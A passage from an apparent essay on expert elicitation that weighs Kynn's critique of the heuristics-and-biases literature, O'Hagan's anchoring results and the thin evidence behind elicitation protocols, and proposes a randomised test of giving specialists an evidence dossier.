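Kynn (2008), in *The 'heuristics and biases' bias in expert elicitation*, criticises statisticians for citing Tversky and Kahneman's papers from the 1970s as the definitive account of how people judge probabilities. According to Kynn, other researchers disputed this work at the time and later studies have largely refuted many of its claims, but writers on elicitation have not noticed.

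Kynn's criticism is partly fair for availability. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt base their entry on availability partly on the 1978 study of causes of death, but Pachur did not find that study's bias towards dramatic deaths in the German and Swiss data. O'Hagan illustrates the bias with air and train crashes, which may show only what newspapers choose to report. But the criticism doesn't account for the mechanics who overlooked ignition faults, or the residents who mistook measles for dengue.

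One possible reply, from O'Hagan's article, is that some of the classic biases are easy to reproduce. People on ten of O'Hagan's training courses judged the probability that more than 8 million Muslims lived in England and Wales, and the probability that more than 2 million did. Those who heard the larger number first gave higher probabilities on average for both questions, with a single exception in one course. This result supports anchoring rather than availability.

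Some precautions are worth taking even if the bias is small. A dossier of evidence, for example, would help even an expert who had a perfect memory but had seen few patients. Splitting only the harmless alternatives is not worth doing if the bias is small, because it can make a good estimate of the harm too low.

### What a proper test would need

Advice on elicitation has long gone beyond the evidence for it. In *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*, a 1990 handbook for the US nuclear regulator, Meyer and Booker suggested ways to counter availability bias, in a chapter that described reducing bias as "More Art Than Science". *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* still reported little empirical support for almost all the choices an interviewer has to make, even though its researchers ran their own controlled experiments.

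Recent studies with real experts mostly apply elicitation methods rather than test them. In *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies*, for example, 11 British clinicians answered a questionnaire on treatments for Crohn's disease before meeting to discuss them. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* comes closer to a test, because the number of cases became known a month after each forecast. The researchers briefly warned the experts about availability bias and gave them a map of recent and total cases. But all the experts received both, so the forecasts can't show whether either one helped.

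O'Hagan argues that testing whole protocols is impractical, because it would take many genuine experts and the true values seldom become known. The researchers at the MYPAN meeting could have avoided the second problem, because they had the results of a finished trial that the specialists had not yet seen. They could have given a dossier to a randomly chosen half of the specialists, then asked all of them to predict the results. Fifteen specialists would be too few to detect any effect that wasn't large, but researchers could repeat the experiment before publishing other trials and combine the results. *Expert opinion in decision-making* already recommends reporting whether experts gave their opinions before or after seeing the evidence.
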